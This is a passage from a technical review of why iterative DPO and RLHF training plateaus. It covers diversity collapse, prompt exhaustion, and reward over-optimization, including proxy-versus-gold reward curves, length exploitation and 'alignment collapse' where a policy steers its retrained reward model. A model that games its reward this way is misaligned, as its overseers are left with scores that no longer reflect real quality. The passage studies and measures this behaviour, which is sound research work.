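Suppose $\eta = 2$ and the best answer's win rate stays 0.1 higher than the second-best answer's. With $\alpha = 1$, the best answer's log-odds against the second-best grow by 0.2 every round, so its odds increase 2.7-fold after 5 rounds and about 22,000-fold after 50. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the increase levels off at 7.4-fold, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ at 1.5-fold. A fixed reference model therefore preserves some variety, but only a little if $\alpha$ is close to 1. Chen and colleagues also prove that when $\alpha$ and the update are both small enough, the loop settles on a single policy that gives every answer some probability,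 whatever the preferences.

They reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO. However, the theorem describes the long run, and most published loops stop after a few rounds. It also doesn't show that quality declines, since the policy collapses onto the answer the labeler ranks highest.

### Does restoring diversity restore the gains?

In reinforcement learning, samples that become too alike could plausibly cause learning to stall. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which entropy fell, the samples for each prompt grew alike, their rewards stopped differing, and learning stalled. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that was fine-tuned too much before reinforcement learning. Its lowest token entropy fell by 62% over the same training steps in which pass@10 collapsed.

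The same thing can happen in iterative DPO when all the samples for a prompt become right or all become wrong. But forming pairs doesn't require variety among correct answers. If the policy gives the same right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half, 30 samples will almost always supply a valid pair.

The most direct test with DPO comes from Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*. They ran up to six rounds on Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning, separately for GSM8K and MATH. The ordinary loop sampled 10 or 50 solutions per problem, labeled them by final answer, and made at most five pairs from them. DIVE changed which answers went into the pairs:

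1. It enlarged the pool by adding the answers from all earlier rounds.
2. It removed answers whose embeddings were extreme outliers, because selecting for variety alone had lowered accuracy.
3. It chose a random answer, then repeatedly added whichever remaining answer made the selection most diverse.

The table compares the best round of each run with 50 samples per problem. The diversity scores cover correct answers only.

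| Task and method | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary loop | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8 | 97.5 |
| GSM8K, DIVE | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2 | 97.2 |
| MATH, ordinary loop | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6 | 60.6 |
| MATH, DIVE | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4 | 58.6 |

DIVE raised distinct n-grams by 45% on GSM8K and 13% on MATH. Pass@1 rose by 0.4 points on GSM8K, or about five problems, and by 0.8 points on MATH, but neither gain is clearly different from zero. Accuracy typically peaked between the fourth and sixth rounds and then leveled off, with or without the extra diversity.

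Pass@50 did not rise either, so the added variety didn't help the policy solve more problems. The policy may have been writing solutions it already had in different ways. The differences weren't only in wording, because Qin and colleagues also found higher diversity on several other measures, including distinct chains of equations on GSM8K.

Diversity may also not have been the limiting factor in these runs. On GSM8K, the ordinary loop could solve 97.5% of the test problems within 50 attempts, yet its pass@1 stalled near 72%. The policy could still generate correct answers to most of the problems it failed on a single attempt, so a shortage of alternatives probably doesn't explain the stall. A run that had lost much more diversity might respond differently.

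Diverse Preference Optimization takes a similar approach without a series of rounds. It samples a pool of answers, scores them with a reward model, and forms two groups from those near the top and bottom of the score range, with a parameter $\rho$ setting how wide the groups are. The chosen answer is the most unusual one in the high-scoring group, and the rejected answer is the most typical one in the low-scoring group. Unusualness can be measured by how improbable the answer is under the model, how rare its words are, or how a language-model judge rates it.

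Choosing pairs this way raised the diversity score on the invented-person task from 8.5% with ordinary online DPO to 54.1%, while the reward model's average quality score stayed almost the same. On a task of suggesting five words for a story, one setting gave 74.6% more variety than DPO, but its quality score was 6.4% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues show that diversity loss comes partly from how developers choose pairs. They did not test whether a policy trained this way keeps improving for more rounds.

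The best evidence that these changes can prolong progress comes from Zeng and colleagues, again with self-training. Before each round, B-STAR tries different sampling temperatures and reward thresholds on 600 training problems. For each problem, it calculates

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\frac{n'}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of selected answers, $n'$ the number that are both correct and unique, and $n^*$ a target number. The next round uses the settings with the highest average. In the comparison below, the baseline also had the process reward model but kept its settings fixed.

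| Settings adjusted each round | GSM8K pass@1 (%) | MATH pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| Reward threshold only | 49.1 | 24.6 |
| Temperature only | 53.1 | 25.0 |
| Both | 53.8 | 27.8 |

The full method kept improving after the fixed loop had stalled, and it beat the best fixed settings found by a search. With Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model, its advantage was smaller, at 1.9 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH.

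Diversity alone may not explain this benefit. B-STAR used a temperature of 0.5 in the first round and 0.8 in the second, both lower than the baseline's 1.0, and later rounds never went above 1.1. Some of the benefit may have come from more accurate training answers early on, with only slightly more exploration later. The method also changed which answers passed the reward threshold. An experiment to isolate the effect of diversity would have to hold the accuracy and number of training answers constant.

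### Concentration can be a sign of success

Preference training is supposed to concentrate probability on good answers, so some loss of diversity is intended. In the earlier ideal example with one good answer, one bad answer and $\beta = 0.5$, the entropy started at 0.50 and was 0.65, 0.25 and 0.06 after the first, second and third rounds. By the third round, the gain and the entropy were both small because there was little left to correct, not because one caused the other.

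Qin and colleagues' results partly fit this account. They grouped problems by how often the policy solved them and found that the diversity of correct answers fell by 43.8% on the easiest problems and 19.7% on the hardest. Diversity therefore fell more on the problems where the policy had less left to learn.

DPO can also make answers more diverse. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of a model that went through the same stages of training. The version trained to reason at length lost 62% of its original diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then slightly increased diversity on three math and code tasks. For the other version, DPO caused more of the loss overall, but it still raised diversity on GSM8K. A model may therefore have lost much of its diversity before its first round of preference optimization.

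The GSM8K run of Pang and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. Although the policy had stopped improving, voting over the final model's samples still improved accuracy, which would be impossible if the samples were identical.

Concentration becomes harmful when the policy loses correct answers it has not yet learned to prefer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports this on two sets of math problems, where GRPO and another reinforcement learning method both raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256 below the untrained model's. A falling pass@k is therefore more worrying than a fall in diversity alone, especially on problems the policy still usually gets wrong.

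### What to measure in each round

To find out whether a loss of diversity is causing a stall, a team should record how much the samples for each prompt differ from one another after every round, using the same prompts, number of samples and sampling settings each time. If the team measured diversity only on the training samples, a higher temperature in later rounds, which Pang and colleagues used, could hide a drop in the policy's diversity. A separate set of 32 samples per prompt at a fixed temperature of 1.0 would avoid this.

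For each prompt, the team should log the share of correct samples, the number of distinct final answers, and the average embedding distance, measured separately among correct answers and among incorrect ones. For math or code, they should also count distinct solution methods, since samples can be worded differently but use the same method. They should group prompts by how often the starting policy solved them and report these numbers for each group, along with pass@1 and pass@32. Otherwise, harmless concentration on easy prompts could hide a loss of useful answers on hard ones.

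Diversity loss would be a plausible cause of the stall if samples became more alike on prompts that the policy still often got wrong, and pass@32 fell on those prompts before pass@1 stalled. The team could then repeat the stalled round from the same weights with more varied pairs, keeping the number of pairs, the prompts and the label accuracy the same. If diversity loss caused the stall, pass@1 should start rising again.

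## Is the policy exploiting the reward?

A policy exploits the reward when it raises the labeler's score without raising the quality that the score stands for. Its answers can get worse even as the score keeps rising. The score used in training is called the proxy reward, and the more trusted score used to check it is called the gold reward. Over-optimization means training past the point where the gold reward peaks.

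Labeling errors that consistently favor one kind of answer are especially likely to cause this, because every round makes such answers more common.

### How the gold reward can fall while the proxy rises

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human labels are expensive. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

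The experiments used two optimization methods, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy's top choice was a sponge with 10 samples, but a confused answer about a tornado with 100. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

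Noise in the proxy explains part of this gap. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If an answer's proxy reward is $x$ above average, its gold reward is expected to be above average by

$$x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, the gold reward rises half as fast as the proxy. Noise of this kind can shrink the gains, but it never makes the gold reward fall.

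The gold reward can fall only if the link between the proxy and quality changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn that length is good in general. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, and the extra length stops improving them.

They measured how far the policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where the KL divergence is taken from the initial policy. Two curves fit the gold reward well:

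$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy model and how much data it was trained on. The gold reward is zero for the initial policy, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

Setting the derivative of the second curve to zero gives the peak:

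$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.79, when $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). It falls back to zero at $d \approx 12.2$, or 148 nats. Lowering $b$ to 0.35 roughly doubles the KL divergence at the peak, to 41 nats. In the PPO experiments, larger proxy models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so the policy could move further before the gold reward fell.

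In Gao and colleagues' PPO experiments, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but didn't raise the gold reward at a given KL distance from the initial policy. They warn that this result may depend on the settings.

### Why several short rounds can add up to a long one

Developers usually measure KL divergence from the policy at the start of each round, so those who check only that number could miss how far the policy has moved over all the rounds.

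Suppose every round optimizes the same proxy and moves the policy a distance of 2 (4 nats) from that round's reference model. If all the rounds move the policy in the same direction, the distances add. The table uses the constants above.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL within the round | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distance $d$ from the original model | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
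| KL from the original model | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
| Gold reward | 1.45 | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.35 |
| Gain, before rounding | +1.45 | +0.34 | −0.08 | −0.35 |

The two DICE runs had the same general shape, with a large gain, a small one and then a fall. That similarity is only suggestive, since the constants here are invented and DICE trained with DPO. Adding the distances is also pessimistic. If the rounds moved the policy in unrelated directions, the KL divergences would roughly add, and the policy would be only 16 nats away after four rounds, still short of the peak.

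Retraining the reward model on the latest policy's answers should help. Gao and colleagues work out the effect by assuming that distances add and that each new reward model has the same $a$ and $b$. After $k$ equal rounds covering a total distance $d$, the gold reward is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k)$$

In the example, four rounds would then add 5.78 instead of 1.35, because each round would start a new curve and add another 1.45. Gains can't continue forever without shrinking, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, though they didn't test this.

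### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

DPO's training step has no separate reward model to exploit, but DPO still over-optimizes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used a fixed preference dataset, seven values of $\beta$, and three losses: DPO, IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

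For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. When $\beta$ allowed the policy to move far from the reference model, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model and the IPO loss were less prone to this decline. The logarithmic curve from the PPO experiments also fit these win rates, though a quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. Suppose a dataset contains two contradictory labels, one preferring answer A to B and the other B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that splits all its probability evenly between A and B minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives each a tiny, equal probability and puts the rest on an answer C that nobody labeled. Real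 datasets cover a tiny share of possible answers, so many policies, including bad ones, can fit the labels equally well.

Iterative DPO has some protection against this. If the policy starts writing answer C, that answer will appear in the next round's samples, and the labeler can mark it down. But a labeler that wrongly favors C will make the problem worse. The experiments by Rafailov and colleagues had no later rounds, so they don't show how often either happens.

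### A four-round test with retrained reward models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy against a reward model fitted to preferences. They simulated the human feedback with a 7B gold reward model. The policy was Pythia-410M, fine-tuned on example answers, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. Each round went as follows:

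1. The current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled the pairs.
2. They trained a new proxy reward model on the labels, starting from the same checkpoint every time.
3. They trained the policy against the proxy with 6,000 steps of PPO and a small KL penalty.
4. Every 300 steps, both reward models scored answers to 2,000 held-out instructions.

Most configurations had eight random seeds, and one had four. This is far more repetition than in most of the DPO series.

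The main configuration pooled the preference data from all rounds and restarted the policy from the supervised model each time. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round, and the gold reward at a given KL divergence improved. These gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained even in the fourth. In every round, the full distributions of proxy and gold scores also moved apart again at high KL, which the average scores partly hid.

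Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the loop.

| Part of the loop | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | latest round, equal samples from all rounds, everything pooled | pooling worked best |
| Reward model | latest, average of all scores, lowest score, averaged weights | little difference at 70M |
| Starting policy | supervised model, latest policy, a blend of the two sets of weights | the supervised model was most robust |

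Every method of combining preference data improved on the first round, whose gold reward became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. Pooling's advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, pooling gave the reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so the benefit may come from more data rather than from mixing old and new answers. Equal sampling, which mixed data from all rounds but kept the total fixed, did only slightly better than using the latest data, which supports this reading.

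At the larger size of 160M, scoring each answer by the average or minimum of all the reward models nearly matched the result from pooled data by the fourth round. Both methods require running every saved reward model during policy training.

The starting policy mattered most when a run had already over-optimized. With equal sampling, a policy carried forward from round to round over-optimized again in the second round, and its mean gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting from the supervised model each round, with the same sampling method, improved the results every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to falling entropy, which left the carried-forward policy with little variety to learn from. Blending the weights improved results steadily on average but couldn't recover the seeds that had over-optimized badly.

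More preference data may bring only slow improvement even without these problems. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the best possible gain grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If comparisons set the limit, going from 1,000 to 4,000 raises this bound by about 10%. The curve fit their experiments closely, with a 70B gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6B to 4B. Their proof, however, requires choosing the pairs without any information about the answers' rewards. Pairs from an already trained policy break that assumption, so later rounds could do better than the bound suggests.

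The labels also have to bring in outside information. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a version of iterative retraining that updated the reward model's final layer with labels derived from the original reward model, and reports only a limited improvement over leaving the reward model fixed.

### What a small PPO simulation can show about DPO

The experiment by Wolf and colleagues shows that retraining can reduce over-optimization and that a badly over-optimized policy is a poor starting point for the next round. Both findings are relevant to iterative DPO, which usually starts each round from the latest policy. The exact numbers are unlikely to transfer, because the models are tiny by current standards and PPO keeps scoring new answers with the proxy throughout a round, while a DPO round usually trains on one fixed set of pairs.

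Iterative DPO could exploit the reward less than the policy in this simulation did, because its rounds may be short enough to keep the policy close to answers that the labeler can judge. But it could also exploit the reward more, because many DPO runs use the same reward model throughout without correcting its mistakes, whereas this simulation supplied fresh gold labels every round.

In the restart configuration, gains plateaued after three rounds. Every policy there began from the same supervised model, so the shrinking gains show that each new reward model improved less on the last. In most DPO series, the policy is supposed to build on the previous round, so a plateau after three rounds could have other causes.

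### The clearest exploit is length

Writing longer answers is the best-documented way for a policy to earn a higher score without giving better answers, partly because length is easy to measure. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) ran three rounds on OpenChat-3.5, a 7B model. The labeler was Starling-RM-34B, the reward model suspected of favoring long answers in the meta-rewarding experiment. The first round used existing answers from Nectar, a preference dataset, and later rounds used answers sampled from the latest policy.

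Their method adds a length term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\alpha$ was 0.02 in the second and third rounds. The first round had no penalty.

Suppose the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. At the start of a round both log ratios are zero, so the expression inside $\sigma$ is 2, and the pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88, about seven times as large.

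| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 17.7 | 29.4 | 42.1 | 50.5 | 45.5 |
| Raw win rate (%) | 12.4 | 30.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 57.6 |
| Average length, as AlpacaEval counts it | 1,376 | 2,058 | 1,938 | 2,045 | about 5,600 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 72.0 | 73.7 | 66.4 | 65.8 | – |

Without the penalty, answers grew to about four times their original length, and some contained meaningless repetition. The raw win rate would still make this the better model, by 7 points. After adjustment for length, the penalized model leads by 5 points, which is about two standard errors. (The paper's text gives the unpenalized model's length-controlled win rate as 12%, apparently confusing it with the 12-point gap between its two win rates.)

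The penalized run gained 11.7, 12.7 and 8.4 points in successive rounds, so it was still improving in the third. Not all of this progress carried over to other tests. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, DPO on the first round's data alone scored 22.1%, compared with 20.7% after three penalized rounds and 18.1% after three rounds without the penalty. These differences are within two standard errors, but they are no evidence that the later rounds helped.

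GSM8K accuracy fell more clearly, by 7.3 points (about four standard errors) in the second round, while the answers stayed at a normal length. Training on general chat requests may have made the model worse at mathematics, as in the self-rewarding run. Without GSM8K scores for the unpenalized model, we cannot tell whether the penalty contributed.

A length penalty blocks only one exploit. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a length penalty with a 2.8B model, and the win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. They found that the implicit reward tracked length more closely in smaller models and when the KL budget was tight. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features, of which length is the simplest.

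### When the policy shapes its own reward model

Retraining the reward model adds a complication, because the policy generates the data that the next reward model learns from. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats this as a leader-follower game. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, moves first. The reward model then fits its parameters $\phi$ to the policy's answers by minimizing a loss $L(\theta,\phi)$. The policy's objective is $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, where $J$ is the reward minus the KL penalty and $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the retrained reward model.

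The full gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta F^\top = \nabla_\theta J^\top - \big(\nabla_\phi J\big)^\top \big[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L\big]^{-1} \nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L$$

Ordinary iterative RLHF uses only the first part, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part is the parameter-steering term. Its rightmost factor, $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L$, describes how a change in the policy alters the reward model's training gradient. The inverse matrix converts this into a change in the reward model's parameters, and $\nabla_\phi J$ converts that into a change in the policy's reward. Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving this term out leads to "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits an error in the reward model and retraining on the policy's answers then reinforces that error.

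Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an approximation of the missing term to the reward. In its simplest form, with $r_\phi$ the reward model's score and $U$ the true quality, the correction is

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2$$

An answer gets a penalty if the reward model overrates it and a bonus if the reward model underrates it. The correction is larger when training on the answer would change its score more.

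Because $U$ is unknown in practice, they also propose a version that needs only the last two reward models:

$$r_{\phi_t}(x,y) - r_{\phi_{t-1}}(x,y)$$

If retraining the reward model lowered an answer's score, the model probably overrated that answer before and may still overrate it. A similar correction can be derived for preference pairs.

The exact objective is still the retrained reward model's score, so a policy that optimized it perfectly might also gain by steering the reward model into new mistakes. The simplified correction reduces computation, and it also removes much of this incentive because it accounts only for how training on an answer affects that answer's own score.

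In a small simulation where true quality was known, ordinary training approached the best solution and then moved away from it, while the corrected version reached it. Ordinary training was more likely to fail this way when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. A larger reward model could substantially improve ordinary training, even without the correction.

The language-model experiment gives weaker evidence. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the reward model had only a trainable final layer, and a frozen copy of a 1B Llama model supplied the "true" preferences. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight answers and trained on the one with the highest score. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the final models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering:

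| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences vs. ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction using two reward models vs. ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version had access to the true preferences when choosing answers, which could explain much of its advantage even without foresight. The second is the fairer test and the only practical one. Its one-sided p-value was 0.029, or about 0.057 in a two-sided test, and almost half the comparisons were ties. The table compares only finished models, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training collapsed or just improved less.

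These findings seem to conflict with those of Wolf and colleagues, who found that retraining brought the proxy closer to the gold reward. Different setups may explain this. Their most successful runs kept all previous data and restarted the policy, while the small simulation in this report kept training the same policy and trained the reward model on only the 50 most recent answers. A reward model that is no longer trained on old corrections may be easier to exploit a second time.

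In iterative DPO, the steering term matters only if the labeler learns from the policy's answers, so it is zero when the reward model stays fixed. Self-rewarding loops have a more serious problem, because the policy trains on its own biased labels with no outside preferences to correct them.

### Stalls that a checker rules out

Exploiting a reward model can't explain every plateau. In the GSM8K run of Pang and colleagues, the reward depended only on the final answer, so the policy could earn it with faulty reasoning. But the test was scored the same way, so exploiting this would have raised the test score along with the training reward. The test score leveled off anyway.

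The Lean runs are an even better counterexample, because their scores fell in the last round despite an exact checker.

An exact checker does not prevent the other kind of over-optimization, in which DPO moves probability to answers outside the training pairs. Perfect labels on those pairs don't directly limit how the probabilities of other answers change. This could have contributed to the late declines in the Lean runs. If so, the cause would be the loss or the size of the update, and a better labeler wouldn't fix it.

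### Proxy and gold scores in every round

Reward exploitation shows up as a widening gap between the scores that the training labeler and a trusted labeler give the same answers. To measure this gap, a team could sample answers after each round, using the same held-out prompts and sampling settings, and score them with both labelers. The trusted labeler should have had no part in training and should not share the training labeler's known biases. For example, a judge that favors long answers is a poor check on a reward model that does the same.

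If the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls by more than its measurement error, the policy is exploiting the reward. If the gold reward stays flat instead, the team should first check whether the policy has much room left to improve. If the labeler has saturated, its labels are close to chance and give the policy little direction, so the proxy reward should also stop rising. If both rewards fall, training has probably damaged the policy.

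The proxy scores must be comparable across rounds, so when the labeler changes, the team should score the answers from every round with each saved version of the labeler. With DPO's implicit reward, they should hold the reference model fixed for this test, because changing it resets the scale.

To get the gold score, the trusted labeler could compare each round's answers with the previous round's. With 400 prompts, a win rate of 55% is about two standard errors above 50%. The team should report answer length next to the win rate and repeat the comparison on pairs of similar length.

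They should also record the KL divergence from the original model as well as from the latest reference model. To estimate it, they can sample answers from the current policy and average

$$\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$$

Plotting both scores against the square root of this number would show whether the policy has passed a peak like the one in the worked example. The training statistics can't replace this plot, because Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward reliably predicted a model's win rate.

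## Do fresh prompts and fresh labels restore progress?

A policy can also stall because it has little left to learn from its training prompts. As it improves, it solves more of the prompts on every attempt, so fewer of them yield a valid preference pair. Pang and colleagues suspected that reusing the same problems limited their later gains, and Chen and colleagues made a similar conjecture about the third-round drop in the DICE runs. If they are right, new prompts should restart progress.

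### How a fixed prompt set runs out

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. The chance that $k$ independent samples include both a correct and a wrong answer is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

The second term is the chance that all the samples are correct, and the third is the chance that all are wrong. With $k = 8$, the prompt is usable 99% of the time at $p = 0.5$, 57% at $p = 0.9$, and only 8% at $p = 0.99$ or $p = 0.01$. (More samples per prompt would raise these numbers.)

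The earlier ideal example, in which $p$ starts at 0.2 and $\beta = 0.5$, shows how quickly the supply can disappear:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer as the round begins | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Chance that eight samples give a pair | 83% | 97% | 43% | 8% |

A team that looked only at the first two rounds would think its prompts were becoming more useful.

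Average accuracy is a poor measure of how many usable prompts remain. If the policy solves every problem 60% of the time, 98% of the problems are usable with eight samples per problem. If it solves 60% of the problems 99% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, average accuracy is still about 60%, but only 8% of the problems are usable.

In Pang and colleagues' run on ARC-Challenge, the supply of pairs shrank, as expected from the formula. But in their GSM8K run the supply held steady through the fourth round, so a shortage of pairs did not cause that plateau. The pairs may still have become less useful, because some of the wrong answers sampled at the higher temperature may be ones the policy rarely gives at ordinary settings.

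New prompts from the same source may not give more pairs. Suppose all problems are equally hard and the policy solves its training problems 95% of the time. With eight samples per problem, 34% of those problems yield a pair. If the policy solves unseen problems only 80% of the time, 83% of them yield a pair, so replacing the set would more than double the number of usable prompts. But if it also solves unseen problems 95% of the time, replacing the set does not increase that number, and the team needs harder problems. New prompts could still help by covering methods that the old ones left out.

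Before paying for a new prompt set, a team can check which case it faces by sampling eight answers to each of a few hundred unused prompts. It can then compare the share of usable prompts with the share among the training prompts.

### New problems in every round

Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, ran one series of training rounds with new problems in each round and another with the same problems throughout. Their method, PFPO, needs no human-written answers. For math, the label comes from either GPT-4o's answer or a majority vote over the policy's own samples. In most rounds, they also trained on pairs of partial solutions, ranked by how often the policy reached the right answer from each one.

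Both series began with supervised fine-tuning on 500,000 problems with GPT-4o solutions, followed by one round of preference training on the same problems with GPT-4o's answers as labels. After that, the policy's own votes supplied the labels:

- Llama-3.1-8B trained on problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. Jiao and colleagues split about 790,000 of these into five parts and used a different part in each round.
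- Mathstral-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, trained on the same 300,000 generated problems in every round.

The table gives accuracy on MATH, in percent.

| Run | After GPT-4o labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, new problems | 55.0 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 | +0.9, +0.7, +0.4, +0.4, +0.4 |
| Mathstral-7B, same problems | 66.7 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | – | – | +1.1, +0.8, −0.4 |

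Llama improved for five rounds on new problems, while Mathstral stopped improving after two rounds on repeated problems. This was not a controlled test of new problems, because the models and the sources of the problems differed, and Mathstral started more than 11 points higher. Some training settings also changed between rounds. In the fifth round of the Llama run, for example, the team sampled four times as many partial solutions per problem as in the first.

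The two runs also had different stopping rules. Jiao and colleagues ended the repeated-problem run when they saw no significant improvement, so it had to end with a flat or falling score. The other run continued until there were no new parts of the dataset left.

Over the three rounds the runs share, Llama gained 2.0 points and Mathstral gained 1.5, a small difference. The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so the change between two scores has a standard error of about 1 point if the scores are independent. Mathstral's 0.4-point fall and each of Llama's single-round gains are therefore too small to distinguish from zero. Llama's total gain of 2.8 points over five rounds is clearer, at almost three standard errors.

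New problems did not prevent diminishing returns either. Llama's gains fell by about half after the second round, though this decline is also within sampling error. Its last two rounds used roughly 320,000 new problems and improved it by 0.8 points.

Mathstral's results on hard problems suggest that its repeated set was still useful in the second round. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,580 test problems that the fine-tuned Mathstral got wrong even with a majority vote over 16 answers. Accuracy on them rose from 23.6% to 24.6% in the first self-labeled round and to 26.7% in the second. The second gain is about 33 problems, out of a net gain of about 40 on the whole test.

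The team first tried NuminaMath on Mathstral too and saw no improvement. They attribute this to Mathstral having trained on the collection before they obtained the model. Whether a prompt is fresh may therefore depend on everything the model has trained on, including data from before the first round.

### Labels that improve with the policy

A majority vote gives new labels whenever the policy changes, even if the problems stay the same. If the policy becomes more accurate, its votes should too.

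The order of the first two rounds affected the result more than any later round did. When Mathstral trained with GPT-4o's labels first and its own votes second, it reached 66.7% and then 67.8% on MATH. In the opposite order, with the same two sets of problems, it reached 64.6% and then 65.2%. The final difference of 2.6 points is nearly three standard errors. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the better data should come first. One likely reason is that the GPT-4o round made Mathstral more accurate before it labeled its own answers.

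Programming problems show more directly how such labels change. A program needs several tests, and Jiao and colleagues built them as follows:

1. An outside language model wrote about ten test inputs for each problem.
2. The policy wrote many programs, and each program ran on every input.
3. The most common output for an input became the expected output.
4. A program's score was the share of tests it passed. A pair combined a high-scoring program with one that scored clearly lower.

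The policy was DeepSeek-Coder-7B. The first round used 5,000 problems from APPS, a programming dataset. The second round added about 9,000 problems from another source, and the third added about 6,400 from a different source again. Each new set was mixed with the earlier problems.

To check the labels, the team ran a known correct program on the tests for APPS problems. In the first round, 62.7% of the expected outputs were right. The share rose to 66.8% in the second and stayed there in the third. For tests built from GPT-4o's programs, the share was 82.4%.

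The DPO models that also trained on partial programs scored 17.4%, 18.5% and 19.1% on APPS in successive rounds, up from 15.4% after fine-tuning. New problems did not stop the gains from shrinking, from 2.0 points to 1.1 and then 0.6. The third round looks like a recovery only if the “second-round” score is the 18.0% from a model trained with ordinary DPO. The policy may still have improved a little in the third round, with labels that were no better than before.

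Starting with a better labeler made no lasting difference on this task. When the first round's tests came from GPT-4o's programs, accuracy was 17.9% after that round, 18.9% after the next, and the same 19.1% at the end.

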